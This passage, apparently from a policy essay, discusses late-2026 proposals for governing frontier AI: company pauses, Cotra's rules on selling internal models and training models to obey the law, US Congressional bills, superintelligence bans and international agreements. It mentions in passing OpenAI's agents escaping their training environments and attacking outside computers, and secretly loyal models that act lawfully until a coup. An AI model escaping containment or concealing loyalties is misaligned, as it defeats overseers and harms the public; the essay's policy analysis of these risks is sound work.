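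If one company stopped alone, the effect would depend mostly on what others did next. If OpenAI and Google carried on, they would bring AI to the same point a few months later. If the shock persuaded governments to act, stopping might achieve far more than a waiting period would. Nobody knows which is more likely. A law would avoid this problem within one country, because every company there would have to wait and none would fall behind its domestic competitors.

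Some critics don't think Amodei should have a leading part in writing that law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. But in the newer essay Amodei asks for more outside control than self-policing would provide. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports his argument that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to pass stricter rules. Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm caused by carelessness. A company that wanted weak rules would be unlikely to ask for either of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions,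 though he considers even the safety standards that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

### Selling the best models and making them obey the law

Cotra's remedies deal more directly with a company that might overpower a government. In June 2026, she considered trying to keep several companies equally capable, but saw that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She was more interested in two other rules.

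The first would bar a company from using a model internally unless anyone could buy it. The company could no longer design weapons or outwit officials with AI that only it had, because the army, the police and its competitors could buy the same model.

Criminals could also use the models released under Cotra's rule. OpenAI's best public models can already break into a hardened network when nobody is defending it and the safeguards are off. But the rule wouldn't force a company to release a dangerous model, because the company could leave the model unused until it had tested it and built safeguards. If some abilities remained too dangerous to sell to everyone, a regulator might let the company sell them only to vetted buyers, such as government security agencies. That would protect the state from the company, but it would also bring back some of the narrow access that makes a coup by officials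 easier.

The rule would also need to cover price and quantity. Otherwise, a company could technically comply while charging outsiders a million dollars a question, or while running a million copies for itself and leaving outsiders only enough chips to run a thousand.

Cotra's second rule would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that made it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. If a chief executive told such a model to disable the army's radios, it would refuse. But it would have the same trouble with disputed laws as a robot soldier, and a leader who controls parliament can change the law. The rule would therefore protect a state from a company better than it would protect citizens from their own government. Even so, many orders plotters would have to give, such as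 orders to arrest judges or fire on a parliament, are plainly illegal in a democracy.

As Cotra says, an outsider would need to check compliance with both rules. For the first, the outsider could compare the models running in the company's datacentres with those on sale. The second is much harder to check, because a secretly loyal model would behave lawfully until the coup. The outsider would have to examine how the company had trained the model, and probably how it had trained earlier models too.

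Nate Sharpe, a reader of Cotra's essay, asked whether it might be better to stop AI from matching human researchers in the first place. Some members of Congress want something similar.

### Bills and bans in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a more drastic bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. None of the four had become law by then.

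| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would add to the state's powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Approval of advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
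| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in September | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, a pause in advanced AI development, and a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Approval before release would work well against a product that helps criminals, but less well against dangers that arise before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's training and testing environments, and a company planning a coup would have no reason to apply for permission to sell the model it meant to use.

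The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, because its evaluators would see what happens inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The owners of the computers that OpenAI's agents attacked in July could presumably have claimed damages under such a rule. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

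Any of these laws would also strengthen the executive branch, and a president could abuse the power to block models. In August a judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. An administration willing to do that might judge a model's safety by whether its developer had criticised or supported the government. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions in court. Those safeguards would slow the regulator down, so it might also need the power to block a model for a few weeks while a judge considers the case.

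A regulator of frontier models would also have little reason to intervene when a tax ministry replaces its staff with a safe, legal and fairly ordinary AI system. To avoid depending on the system permanently, the ministry would have to keep enough trained people to work without it, and have them practise doing so. Ministers can order this without a new law, but they would have to pay for staff who seemed unnecessary.

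### The case for prohibition

Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The urgency makes sense if governments could later lose the ability to enforce a ban. A ban would also address every danger that requires superintelligence, whoever controls it, so it would cover more than any of the rules for individual companies.

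Nobody has a test for superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after somebody had built it. The Sanders and Casar bill tries to avoid this by also banning systems with precursor traits, but Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend, because it targets what developers do rather than how intelligent the resulting system is. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, since AI already writes much of the companies' code.

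A ban also needs enforcement abroad. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. Supporters of a ban can reply that frontier models still need huge datacentres and scarce chips, which are much easier to monitor than ordinary software. This reply gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and it doesn't settle who would inspect a government's own laboratory. If a state banned private superintelligence but exempted its army, it would create the single government project that Forethought warns against.

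Passing any of this will be difficult while Trump opposes robust regulation, because Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for restrictions are growing.

### International steps

No national law can stop a developer in another country. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it, and he welcomed a White House step towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline can't make either country disclose an accident, but it could prevent a war if a runaway system attacked one country's power grid and that country would otherwise have blamed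 the other's government.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts could still help countries without a frontier developer, such as Australia, which learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal about three months after it happened.

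Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can't send inspectors into American or Chinese datacentres unless those governments agree. If both did, each could check that the other was keeping to the same limits without hacking its datacentres or threatening to bomb them.
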